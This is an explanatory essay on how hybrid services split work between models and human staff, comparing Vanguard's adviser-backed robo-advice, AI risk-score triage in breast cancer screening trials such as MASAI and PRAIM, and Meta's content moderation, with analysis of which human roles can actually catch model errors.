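# What hybrid financial advice, radiology triage and content moderation teach about dividing oversight work

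## What a hybrid service is and what its humans are for

A hybrid service is one whose output depends on both a model and paid staff. The model may be a simple program that picks investment funds or a large neural network that reads images. Investment firms, hospitals and social media companies all run hybrid services, but they divide the work in different ways. Some staff check the model's output, while others explain it or do work that the model does not do.

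In one service from Vanguard, the American fund company, an algorithm draws up each client's financial plan and runs the portfolio. Clients can phone a human adviser, who explains what the algorithm does and helps with related matters such as tax, cash flow and estate planning. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) describes the service using data that end in 2018, but it still pairs virtual planning tools with human advisers, according to NerdWallet's *Vanguard Personal Advisor Review 2026*.

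In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, an AI system gave mammograms a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read them. It also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists to see. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarises the trial.

When a Facebook user reports a post, software checks it first. If the software can analyse the post, it acts on it or leaves it alone, so the report may never reach a person. Unclear posts go into a queue for human review, ranked by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, set out this procedure in 2024. The human role has shrunk since then. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported the company's statement that AI already does half of its content review.

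Meta keeps people on the unclear posts on the grounds that they tend to decide such cases better than technology does. The psychologist Paul Fitts took a similar approach to air traffic control in 1951, when he listed what humans excel in and what machines excel in. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept that such lists contain some truth but call them a trap for regulators. Putting a person next to a model changes what the person does, and the pair can end up with the weaknesses of both, as when the human slows the machine down but still has no time to think. A hybrid service therefore has to be judged as a whole, because good test scores for the model and good credentials for the staff do not show how well the two work together.

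### Which roles can catch an error

Oversight is human work that can detect and correct a model's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines it similarly, as people monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when they see a risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum et al., 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to avert the harm, knowledge of when and how to act, control over her own actions, and the intention to prevent the harm. Vanguard's adviser may have plenty of skill and goodwill, but the algorithm controls the portfolio, so she is not overseeing the algorithm during that phone call.

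There are good reasons to employ her anyway. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person in an automated system can serve. These include correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, bearing liability, slowing the process down, preserving jobs, and helping users deal with the system. A person could serve most of these purposes without correcting any of the model's errors.

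Humans in the three services fill six roles: explaining the output, deciding with the model's help, deciding only the cases passed to them, checking a sample, hearing appeals, and designing and evaluating the system.

Someone who explains the output catches errors only by chance. A client might mention an illness or a debt that the plan ignores, and the adviser can report it if the firm gives her a way to. Crootof and colleagues point out that such people may only appear to be part of the decision, and that the appearance alone can make the result easier to accept.

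A radiologist who decides with the model's help has the widest reach because she can catch a missed tumour or a false alarm in an individual case before the decision affects the patient. To do this, she has to form her own judgment. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose testing whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by independent means. They think a radiologist in breast screening could. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer overlay could not, and so has less to check the computer against.

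Baum and Laux also define oversight more strictly than most writers. In their scheme, a person whose approval the process requires is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it and can step in but isn't needed for it to run. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, is part of the process and oversees nothing. They allow one person to hold both positions, but worry that whoever runs a process loses critical distance from it. Gaube and colleagues are less strict, and count a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes as both a user and an overseer. Their usage fits hospital work better, but the stricter scheme is still a useful reminder that a required signature isn't evidence that anyone checked the case.

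When a moderator decides only the cases that the software passes on, the software has often made no decision yet, so the moderator makes one and there is no error to correct. If the software has wrongly marked a harmless post as a likely violation, the moderator can clear it. But posts that the software confidently gets wrong never enter the queue, so even a careful moderator cannot correct them.

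Audit samples can reach those confident errors because the service draws cases for human review at random, whatever the model's score. Baum and Laux note that a weekly audit corrects the system's future behaviour, for instance through new settings or retraining, but leaves the decisions already made unchanged. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of people who do such periodic reviews, likewise describes their power to correct as displaced in time. A service can avoid this delay by holding back its decisions until the review is over, but it then takes longer to deliver them. Audits can also cover the work of the people in the service. Gaube and colleagues give an example in which clinicians use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, and a senior radiologist audits the resulting decisions. The radiologist can find mistakes that the tool made and the clinician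 accepted.

People who hear appeals can reverse individual decisions, but only after those decisions have taken effect and only if someone complains. Some errors are therefore more likely to be appealed than others. A user whose account disappears has good reason to object, but someone whose fraudulent post stays up has none, and a woman whose cancer both the software and the radiologist missed does not know that there is anything to contest. Appeals also do not always reach a human. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta says that it gives people the opportunity to appeal, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only appeal against a wrongful ban is often to more AI.

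The people who design and evaluate the system choose the score above which the software acts alone, measure error rates over thousands of cases, and watch for drift, a change in a model's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It can prevent a whole class of future errors but will rarely save a particular client from a bad decision. The designers also set limits on the other roles, because they decide which cases the moderators see and whether anyone draws an audit sample.

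### Allocation and assistance

Two of these roles correspond to allocation and assistance, two basic ways of dividing decisions. In allocation, either the model or a person decides each case. In assistance, a person decides with the model's output in view. Computer scientists tend to study these as separate problems. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) says that research on deferral, in which a model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, studies a mutually exclusive choice. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) studies the opposite setting, in which a person makes every decision and the model only assists.

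Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, fit both into one framework. Their setting is a yes-or-no task, such as judging whether a statement is true. For each case an AI produces a probability *x* that the answer is yes. They assume that these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all cases with *x* = 0.9 the answer really is yes nine times in ten. Whoever designs the service then has two choices to make:

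- For which values of *x* should the service answer automatically?
- In the remaining cases, how much should the human see: the exact probability, a rough signal such as a red, yellow or green light, or nothing?

In pure assistance, the human decides every case and always sees the AI's probability. In pure allocation, the AI decides the cases in which *x* is close to 0 or 1, and the human decides the rest without seeing the probability. In a mixed design, the AI decides those same confident cases, and the human sees the probability when deciding the others.

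The framework also lets a designer estimate in advance how many errors automation will make. If the service always follows the AI, its chance of being right on a case is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If it automatically answers yes to 100 cases with *x* = 0.95, about five answers will be wrong, and no reviewer will see them. Under assistance, a reviewer might catch some of those errors but might also change some correct answers to wrong ones. Which design makes fewer errors depends on how people respond when they see *x*, which can't be determined from the definitions.

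Meta's procedure is mostly allocation. The Swedish screening is assistance, because at least one radiologist reads every mammogram, but the score also determines how much human attention each image gets. This is triage, the use of a model's score to set which cases people see, in what order, and how many people see each one. At Vanguard, the algorithm manages every client's investments and the adviser does a different kind of work, so the service doesn't fit well as either allocation or assistance.

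### Counting the errors

A single accuracy figure is not enough to compare the mistakes these arrangements make. Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 contain a real problem, such as a tumour or a post that breaks the rules. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Model flags the case | Model passes the case | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real problem | 9 | 1 | 10 |
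| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the model catches, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Sensitivity and specificity can also be measured for a human reviewer, or for a reviewer and a model working together.

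The model in the table is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. A program that passed every case would be right in 990, but its sensitivity would be zero. When problems are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how often a system correctly passes harmless cases.

The column of flagged cases shows what a reviewer would find in her queue. Only 9 of the 108 are real, so eleven of every twelve cases she opens are false alarms. Raising the prevalence to 10% would change her work considerably, even with the same model, because the queue would then hold 90 real problems and 90 false alarms.

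The designers could lower the score at which the model flags a case and perhaps catch the tenth problem too. But catching more true cases typically brings more false alarms, as Crootof and colleagues observe. How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In breast cancer screening, a false alarm means recalling a woman who does not have the disease, and in moderation it can mean deleting a harmless post.

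The six roles differ widely in their chance of catching the one missed problem. A radiologist who reads all 1,000 cases could find it, but a moderator who sees only the flagged ones could not. An auditor who draws 50 of the 1,000 at random has a one-in-twenty chance of coming across it. An appeal would require the person harmed to know about the problem, and an adviser who explains the results would probably describe this case as clean.

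### Three questions about the human part

All these people count as "human involvement", so a service that employs any of them can truthfully claim to have it. The value of that claim depends on three questions. How does the service actually divide the work, and which staff can change an outcome? What happens to human review when the number of cases grows but the number of reviewers does not? Do the staff do what the service tells clients, users and regulators they do?

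The table shows why the question about volume matters. At the same rates, a million cases would send 108,000 to reviewers, and the service would have to hire more staff, rush the staff it has, or flag a smaller share of cases. Each of those affects how many errors people catch. Disclosure matters because outsiders can seldom see how the work is divided. A client on the phone with a knowledgeable person can't easily tell whether that person has any say over her portfolio.

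Content moderation has the same parts as hybrid financial advice and radiology triage: a model that scores cases, a staff too small to review them all, and the risk of serious mistakes in both directions. It differs in that it delivers a decision to keep or remove a post, not advice. Its review queues are the largest of the three and the best documented. Meta writes that it uses reviewers' choices to train its software "across millions of decisions", a scale at which the effects of volume are easy to see. Investors can question their advisers and patients can ask for a second reading, but someone whose post is removed will normally never speak to the moderator responsible, and software may have removed it without human review.

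## Division by function in hybrid robo-advice

A robo-adviser is a program that picks and manages a client's investments. A hybrid robo-adviser adds human advisers, who usually do different work from the program. Under this division by function, an adviser can do her whole job well without ever checking the algorithm's decisions.

Vanguard launched its hybrid service, Personal Advisor Services (PAS), in May 2015 for clients with at least $50,000 (Vanguard, 2015). The company has since renamed PAS, and in 2022 it opened a more automated service alongside it, called Personal Advisor. The Wealth Advisor, a trade publication, put the assets in Vanguard's hybrid business at $324 billion in mid-2024.

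### A client's path through the service

Suppose a man of 64, the average age of PAS clients, has managed his own Vanguard account until now and moves to PAS. He first gives his age, income, wealth, investment horizon and preferences. The algorithm uses these to draw up a financial plan with a goal such as retirement, a cash flow forecast and an estimate of how likely he is to reach the goal. It also puts him on one of five glide paths, which set his mix of stocks and bonds according to his age and circumstances. However, Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, reported that 96% of clients were on just two of the five paths, and that portfolios consisted mostly of the same four index funds (funds that track a whole market).

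He then books a call with an adviser, who explains the plan and completes his enrolment. PAS required this call. Vanguard (2021) also promised PAS clients that it would not carry out or change a plan without their approval. Once he approves, the service trades on his behalf, reviews the account every quarter and rebalances it if necessary. If his target is 50% stocks and a rising market has raised his share to 56%, it sells some stocks and buys bonds.

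From then on, the adviser's work has less to do with the portfolio. If the client wants a regular income, he and the adviser can agree on a cash reserve of, say, $20,000, with upper and lower limits. Cash above the upper limit goes into the portfolio. When the reserve drops below the lower limit, the adviser sells investments to refill it. He can also call her about tax, his estate or the handover of a family business. Vanguard (2026) describes these arrangements in its brochure for Personal Advisor Wealth Management, one of the services that grew out of PAS.

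The newer Personal Advisor service makes the human part optional. According to Vanguard (2024), a client can enrol entirely online and never has to book a call.

### What an adviser can change

In the Wealth Management service, a proprietary model sets the target for stocks from the client's risk tolerance and other answers. The adviser then settles the final plan with the client. If she realises that he has overstated his appetite for risk, she can have him correct the answer, and the model will use the new one. She can also help him keep shares that the model would sell, provided they fit the firm's guidelines, or change the order in which he draws on his accounts.

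She has little freedom beyond that. The recommendations normally consist of Vanguard funds, and she can't change his strategy without his consent. In Vanguard's *What to expect with a new advisor*, a letter for clients whose adviser has changed, the new adviser promises to follow the firm's methodology.

So an adviser can correct what goes into the model, but she has no way to fix it if the model handles a correct answer badly. Even correct information may have only a limited effect. In Personal Advisor, a client can add accounts he manages himself elsewhere. These may affect the forecast of whether he will reach his goals, but Vanguard does not let them alter the portfolio it recommends. If a client added an account at another broker that held most of his savings in one risky stock, Vanguard would still recommend the same portfolio.

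Corrections also depend on the client speaking up. In Wealth Management, Vanguard contacts clients at least once a year to ask whether their circumstances have changed. If a client doesn't answer, the firm assumes that nothing has changed.

Greig and colleagues tested whether PAS advisers affected their clients' investments. Market movements and the client's age together explained over 71% of the variation in monthly returns, and adding the adviser's identity explained hardly any more. The researchers concluded that advisers play virtually no role in the allocation.

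This is good evidence that advisers don't push all their clients the same way, for instance towards more stocks, but weaker evidence that they don't make individual corrections. An adviser who moved one anxious client into bonds and a more relaxed one into stocks would leave her average unchanged, and the test would miss both changes. It would also miss corrections that all advisers made equally often.

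### Which advisers keep their clients

Which adviser a client gets might not matter if advisers barely touch the portfolio. Greig and colleagues examined this using PAS records from January 2014 to March 2018 and published a first analysis in 2023. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) extends that analysis. It no longer names Vanguard, but it reports the same average balance of $758,378. Greig works at Vanguard, so this is partly a firm's study of its own service.

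PAS assigned clients to advisers in a way the researchers call quasi-random. A scheduling system matched the times a new client was free with openings in advisers' calendars, which depended on workload. This matters because the comparison would mean little if the best advisers got the easiest clients. Clients of different advisers were alike in wealth, holdings and past returns. They differed slightly in age, sex and years with Vanguard, but adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

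The researchers measured advisers' skill by client retention rather than investment returns, because the advisers don't choose the investments. For each client, they calculated the share of his adviser's other clients who stayed with the service. They excluded the client himself so that his own departure wouldn't count as evidence that his adviser was bad. They then split advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups.

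The table gives the share of clients who quit in a month, calculated from the estimates in both versions. The first version sorted months by whether the stock market had fallen the month before, and the second by whether the client's own average return since joining was negative.

| | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023: market had not fallen | 0.369% | 0.283% | 23% |
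| 2023: market had fallen | 0.505% | 0.296% | 41% |
| 2025: average return not negative | 0.442% | 0.335% | 24% |
| 2025: average return negative | 0.620% | 0.432% | 30% |

The reductions look large partly because few people quit. Over a year of calm markets, low-retention advisers would lose about 4.4 of every hundred clients and high-retention advisers about 3.4. But the gap grows over time, and after three years 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of the others.

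The 2023 version also examines why advisers reduce quitting. Clients might quit because they expect poor returns from an algorithm, are unsure what to expect, or dislike dealing with one. Experienced clients have already seen the returns, so their expectations should no longer depend much on what an adviser told them at the start. High-retention advisers still reduced quitting among these clients by about 21% in calm markets. Greig and colleagues inferred that advisers help mostly by reducing clients' dislike of dealing with an algorithm.

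That inference depends on experienced clients having made up their minds about the algorithm. In the 2023 data they seemed to have, because a market fall had no clear effect on how many of them quit. The 2025 version instead used each client's own return in the previous month, and a loss raised quitting among experienced clients nearly as much as among newer ones. Its introduction states that advisers matter more for newer clients, but its estimates of this effect are larger for experienced ones. The finding that some advisers keep more clients is solid, but the explanation for it is much weaker.

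According to meeting records, clients of high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with them, against 115 minutes for other advisers' clients. The whole difference came from meetings the adviser arranged, mostly ones beyond the routine check-ins the firm required. In bad markets, low-retention advisers spent more time with their clients than high-retention advisers did. Greig and colleagues think it was too late by then to reassure those clients. This explanation fits the data, but nobody assigned meetings at random, and advisers who arrange extra meetings may also be better at their jobs in other ways.

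### Retention and error correction

This evidence doesn't show that advisers catch the algorithm's mistakes. Every client in the comparison had an adviser, so the 23% measures the difference between two groups of advisers. The effect of having an adviser at all could be larger or smaller.

A retention score also counts every departure as a failure, although some clients have good reason to leave. Vanguard acknowledges that some clients' portfolios have exactly the same allocation as one of its single-fund products, which they could hold without paying an advisory fee. Telling such a client to buy the fund and leave might be excellent advice, but it would lower the adviser's retention score. She could raise her score by persuading a client to stay in a portfolio that didn't suit him.

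In exit surveys, clients who left low-retention advisers more often said that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment philosophy, while those who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. Perhaps the high-retention advisers had explained the method so well that clients objected only to its price, or perhaps they had talked clients out of reasonable doubts without answering them.

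In Greig and colleagues' 2025 model, a client with a high-retention adviser joins PAS with as much confidence in the service as if he had already watched it for about 20 years. With a low-retention adviser, the figure is about 12 years. PAS was only a few years old, so any real evidence behind that confidence had to come from elsewhere, such as the longer history of stock and bond markets. An adviser could produce the confidence by showing a client good evidence or by being persuasive. The researchers note that the client would behave the same way in either case, and they don't try to work out which it was.

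According to the same model, confidence accounts for little of the benefit. Moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of his initial wealth. Around 90% of that value is flow utility, the benefit of being enrolled apart from any effect on his wealth. This could be relief from distrust of the algorithm or the feeling that someone is looking after him. The researchers infer these figures from which clients quit and when, so the figures reflect what clients seem to value and provide little evidence about whether their plans were right.

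The firm also gains. In the model, a high-retention adviser raises the present value of a client's future fees from 1.95% to 2.11% of the client's assets. That gain doesn't make the advisers' work dishonest, but a firm that rewarded only retention would be paying advisers to reassure clients whether or not the clients' doubts were justified. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that Vanguard had made contradictory statements about its advisers' incentive pay.

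The adviser is also badly placed to find the most serious kind of error. A wrong glide path would affect thousands of clients at once, and each adviser would see plans that all looked normal. Finding the error would take someone who compares results across the whole service. Wealth Management has a yearly independent audit covering retirement accounts, but it is meant to check compliance with the conditions of a legal exemption for advice fees.

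### The case for the adviser

There is still a strong argument for employing a human adviser. In the PAS data, advised clients earned about 0.21 percentage points a month more, after the advisory fee, than investors who managed their own money, or roughly 2.5 points a year. If an adviser stops a frightened client from going back to managing his own account, she may save him far more than the service costs. She is then correcting the client's error rather than the algorithm's, and an algorithm may be worse than a person at talking someone out of a panic.

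The figure probably overstates what she saves him. Some of the self-directed investors held only cash, which did badly in years when stocks mostly rose. Clients who left the service could also stay in the market by keeping their Vanguard accounts and managing them themselves. Clients of low-retention advisers were 50% more likely to do this than those of high-retention advisers. Some may have kept the same funds and just stopped paying for advice. Measuring how much an adviser saved them would require tracking what they did with their money after they left.

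The adviser can also learn things that a questionnaire misses. A client may tick "moderate" for risk and then mention on the phone that he sold everything in the last crash, or that he expects to support a sick parent. This information helps only if it changes the plan, and Personal Advisor's rules on outside accounts show that sometimes it won't. PAS advisers at least had a direct way to act on it, because a change in a client's circumstances could lead to a new plan for him to approve.

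Advisers also do work that the algorithm doesn't, such as helping with an estate or a difficult tax question. This help can be worth a lot to a client even if his portfolio doesn't change. In the model of quitting, it would also count as flow utility, so part of that 90% may be practical help. The adviser does this work without any model output to check, and her advice isn't checked by the algorithm. An error in her estate advice could go unnoticed as easily as an error in a glide path.

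Vanguard's own estimate of the value of advice is much higher. A Vanguard slide based on the firm's 2019 paper *Putting a value on your value* puts the gain from its recommended methods at about 3% in net returns, with a warning that the amount may vary significantly. The slide is meant for financial advisers and presents the methods partly as a way to stand out from competitors. The methods include a suitable mix of diversified funds and low costs, which PAS already provides through its algorithm and Vanguard's low-cost funds. The 3% therefore can't be used as an estimate of what the human adds to a hybrid service.

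### Thresholds, caseloads and recent changes

The human attention a client gets depends largely on how much money they have. At Vanguard, clients with less than $500,000 share a team of advisers, and those with more get a dedicated one. NerdWallet's *Vanguard Personal Advisor Review 2024* lists the same $500,000 threshold for Empower, a competitor with a $100,000 minimum. Betterment's Premium service also required $100,000 but offered only a team. The PAS study covers clients with a dedicated adviser, so its results may not apply to those who share a team.

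Access to a human adviser roughly doubles the price of Vanguard's robo-advice. Vanguard's comparison chart lists the purely digital service at about $15 a year for every $10,000 invested and Personal Advisor at about $30. A client with $500,000 would pay about $750 more a year for Personal Advisor.

Caseloads are harder to establish. Rossi reported that all PAS advisers had the same target number of clients but didn't give the number. AdvizorPro, a directory that uses regulatory data, listed 880,958 clients and 1,903 advisory representatives at Vanguard's advisory firm in October 2026, or 463 clients per representative. That figure covers the whole firm and probably includes clients who have no adviser, so the true caseload may be lower.

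An adviser could serve even 463 clients if meetings were as short as those at PAS. At 115 to 133 minutes per client a year, meetings would take about 890 to 1,030 hours, or roughly half of a full-time job. The remaining time would have to cover preparation, paperwork and unexpected calls. PAS also limited its advisers' loads, and those close to full capacity gained only about as many clients as they lost.

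The basic division has changed little in the past two years. Vanguard reported no material changes to Wealth Management in its March 2026 brochure, and NerdWallet still lists the $50,000 minimum and the $500,000 threshold. In August 2026, Vanguard (2026) announced an agreement to buy Altruist, which provides software and holds client assets for financial advisers at other firms. Altruist will operate separately, but it divides the work in a similar way, with software helping to run the accounts and an adviser dealing with the client.

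The bigger change came earlier, with Personal Advisor. Its clients can join without a call with an adviser, and those served by a shared team book later calls themselves. At PAS, the high-retention advisers stood out for arranging extra meetings on their own initiative, mostly before markets fell. Clients who have to book their own calls may not do so until they are already worried.

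## Division by risk score in radiology

Vanguard's advisers and its algorithm do different jobs, but in radiology the model and the radiologist look for disease in the same image, so the radiologist can catch the model's mistakes as long as she sees the scan. Whether she sees it, and how soon, depends on how the hospital uses the model's risk score, an estimate of how likely the scan is to show a problem. Four arrangements are common.

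| Arrangement | Who reads the scan | What happens to a problem the model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the worklist | A radiologist reads every scan, starting with those the model flags | The scan waits behind the flagged ones, but a radiologist still reads it |
| Varying the number of readers | Two radiologists read high-scoring scans and one reads the rest | Only one radiologist has a chance to find it |
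| Marking suspicious areas | Radiologists read every scan and can see the model's marks | The radiologist has to find it without a mark |
| Reporting normal scans alone | The model reports scans it classes as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest | Nobody looks until the patient has symptoms or another scan |

Hospitals can use an AI risk score to divide the reading work and also show radiologists the areas the AI has marked as suspicious. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and they could also see the marks. PRAIM, a larger German study, also used marks, but showed them only after the radiologist had reached a decision.

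### Reading urgent scans first

If radiologists read scans in order of arrival, a scan that shows a brain bleed can wait behind dozens of routine ones. Software that moves it to the top of the queue shortens its turnaround time, the time between a case entering the queue and the decision on it. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* splits the time a scan takes into the wait before a radiologist opens it, which is the only part reordering can shorten, and the time she spends on the report.

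The time saved can be large where waits are long. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a hospital where the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a study of cancer patients whose scans happened to show a blood clot in the lung. The median turnaround time for these scans fell from several days to 91 minutes, although the 91-minute figure covers only clots that the software flagged correctly.

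Triage software saves less time on emergency scans, presumably because radiologists already read them quickly. The same paper cites an emergency setting where the average time to report a brain bleed fell only from 75 minutes to 69. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found significantly shorter waits for inpatients and outpatients with suspected bleeds, but not for emergency patients. A few minutes can still matter in a stroke. The 2026 review cites software that detects blocked brain arteries, which was associated with alerting the treatment team 22 minutes sooner.

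Reordering scans doesn't give radiologists more time to read them. Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes six minutes to read, and the eighth shows a bleed. Moving it to the front saves that patient 42 minutes and delays each of the seven patients ahead by six minutes, so the total wait is the same. This is worthwhile if the seven scans are routine. But if the third scan shows a bleed that the software didn't flag, that patient now waits 18 minutes instead of 12, plus another six for every flagged scan that arrives before theirs is read.

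In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the worklist of a university hospital and warned that X-rays with critical findings the AI missed would drop to the end of the list and wait dangerously long. They also tested a safeguard, a time limit after which any scan moves to the front, whatever its score.

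A clinic in Singapore has something close to such a limit. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a programme, begun in January 2025, in which software classes chest X-rays as "abnormal" or "normal", and radiologists report the abnormal ones the same day and the normal ones by the next day. A doctor who doubts a "normal" result can ask for an early reading. A missed problem should therefore wait about a day at most. But the clinic takes only 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month, and a hospital with a backlog would find it harder to report them that quickly.

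### How MASAI assigned readers

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading. Double reading also needs twice as many readings as single reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

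The MASAI trial tested whether a risk score could determine which women need a second reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

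The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on, which she was supposed to do only after reading the scan herself. This was a sensible precaution, since radiologists in experiments have followed wrong AI advice. For roughly the top 1% of scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were willing to override the software.

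Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's scans to read. This makes it unlikely that the AI group got the better readers. But the radiologists knew which group they were reading, and could have read more carefully in one than in the other.

Transpara's settings should put about a tenth of scans at each score. If exactly a tenth score 10, then out of every 100 women, 90 need one reading and 10 need two, for a total of 110 readings. Double reading for all 100 would take 200, so this saves 45% of the readings.

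In the trial, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, which would bring the total down to about 107 readings per 100 women. The AI group actually had about 115 and the other group 207. Consensus meetings, where two radiologists re-examined the difficult cases (nearly 4% of all cases), would add about as many readings as the extra ones in each group. The AI group had 44% fewer readings than the other group.

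### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines both reports.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
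|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Those sensitivities come from 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it.

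The rate of interval cancers in MASAI was 12% lower with AI, but the trial was designed to test non-inferiority. It tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than screening without AI by more than a margin set in advance, which was a 20% rise in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening passed because 18% is below the margin. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

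The researchers chose the trial's size to rule out a large harm, which takes far fewer women than confirming a small benefit. The 12% difference amounts to 11 women. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

This is still a good result for a hospital without enough radiologists. Even if interval cancers rose by 18%, there would be roughly one extra case for every 3,000 women, and radiologists would be spared nearly half the readings.

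The rise in cancers found at screening is much more certain, at 29% with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. However, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers, known as overdiagnosis, exposes women to treatment they don't need.

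Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and that there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind most associated with overdiagnosis. Comparing the two groups at the next screening round would help show how many of the extra cancers were merely found earlier.

### Triage or marks?

Unlike in the control group, most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the radiologists saw scores, marks and an instruction to recall the highest-scoring women. With only two groups, the trial can't show how much each of these differences contributed. That would take more groups, such as one with triage but no marks, and one with marks but two readers for every scan.

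Removing a second reader doesn't find cancers, so the rise in detection most likely came from the marks or the score that radiologists saw on their screens. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists suspect cancer more readily in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

Comparing MASAI with other studies doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because the studies differ in too many ways. *ESR Essentials*, a European guide to AI in breast imaging, cites an experiment in which AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that used AI in screening in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its software, or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read.

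Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening. It quotes Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, as saying that the bar to getting started is rather low because it mostly involves adding software to existing systems. Installation may be that simple, but a hospital that used the scores to drop second readings and left out the marks or the reading instructions would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

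### Cancers with low scores

A cancer that scores 9 or less gets only one reader, and one that scores 7 or less also gets no marks. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested how often this would happen with the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%, so the update improved recognition only of cancers that radiologists were already catching.

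Norwegian data give a rough estimate of how many cancers would be missed without the second reading. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 949 cancers found by screening, of which 69 had an AI score below 10. For 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had thought the scan suspicious. A single radiologist picked at random would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the 949 cancers. That is a small loss next to a 29% gain, but the estimate assumes that seeing a low score doesn't make the remaining radiologist less careful.

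### PRAIM and the safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, with or without AI. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of the scans as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these scans without seeing any marks. If she judged one harmless, the software showed an alert and highlighted the suspicious area, and she could change her decision or keep it.

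The safety net leaves the radiologist's first judgment alone and interrupts her only when she and the software disagree. In the AI group of 260,739 women, it worked as follows:

- The software rated 3,959 scans as highly suspicious.
- In 2,233 of these, a radiologist had passed the scan and saw the alert.
- Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 cases.
- Of these women, 541 came back for more tests, and 204 had cancer.

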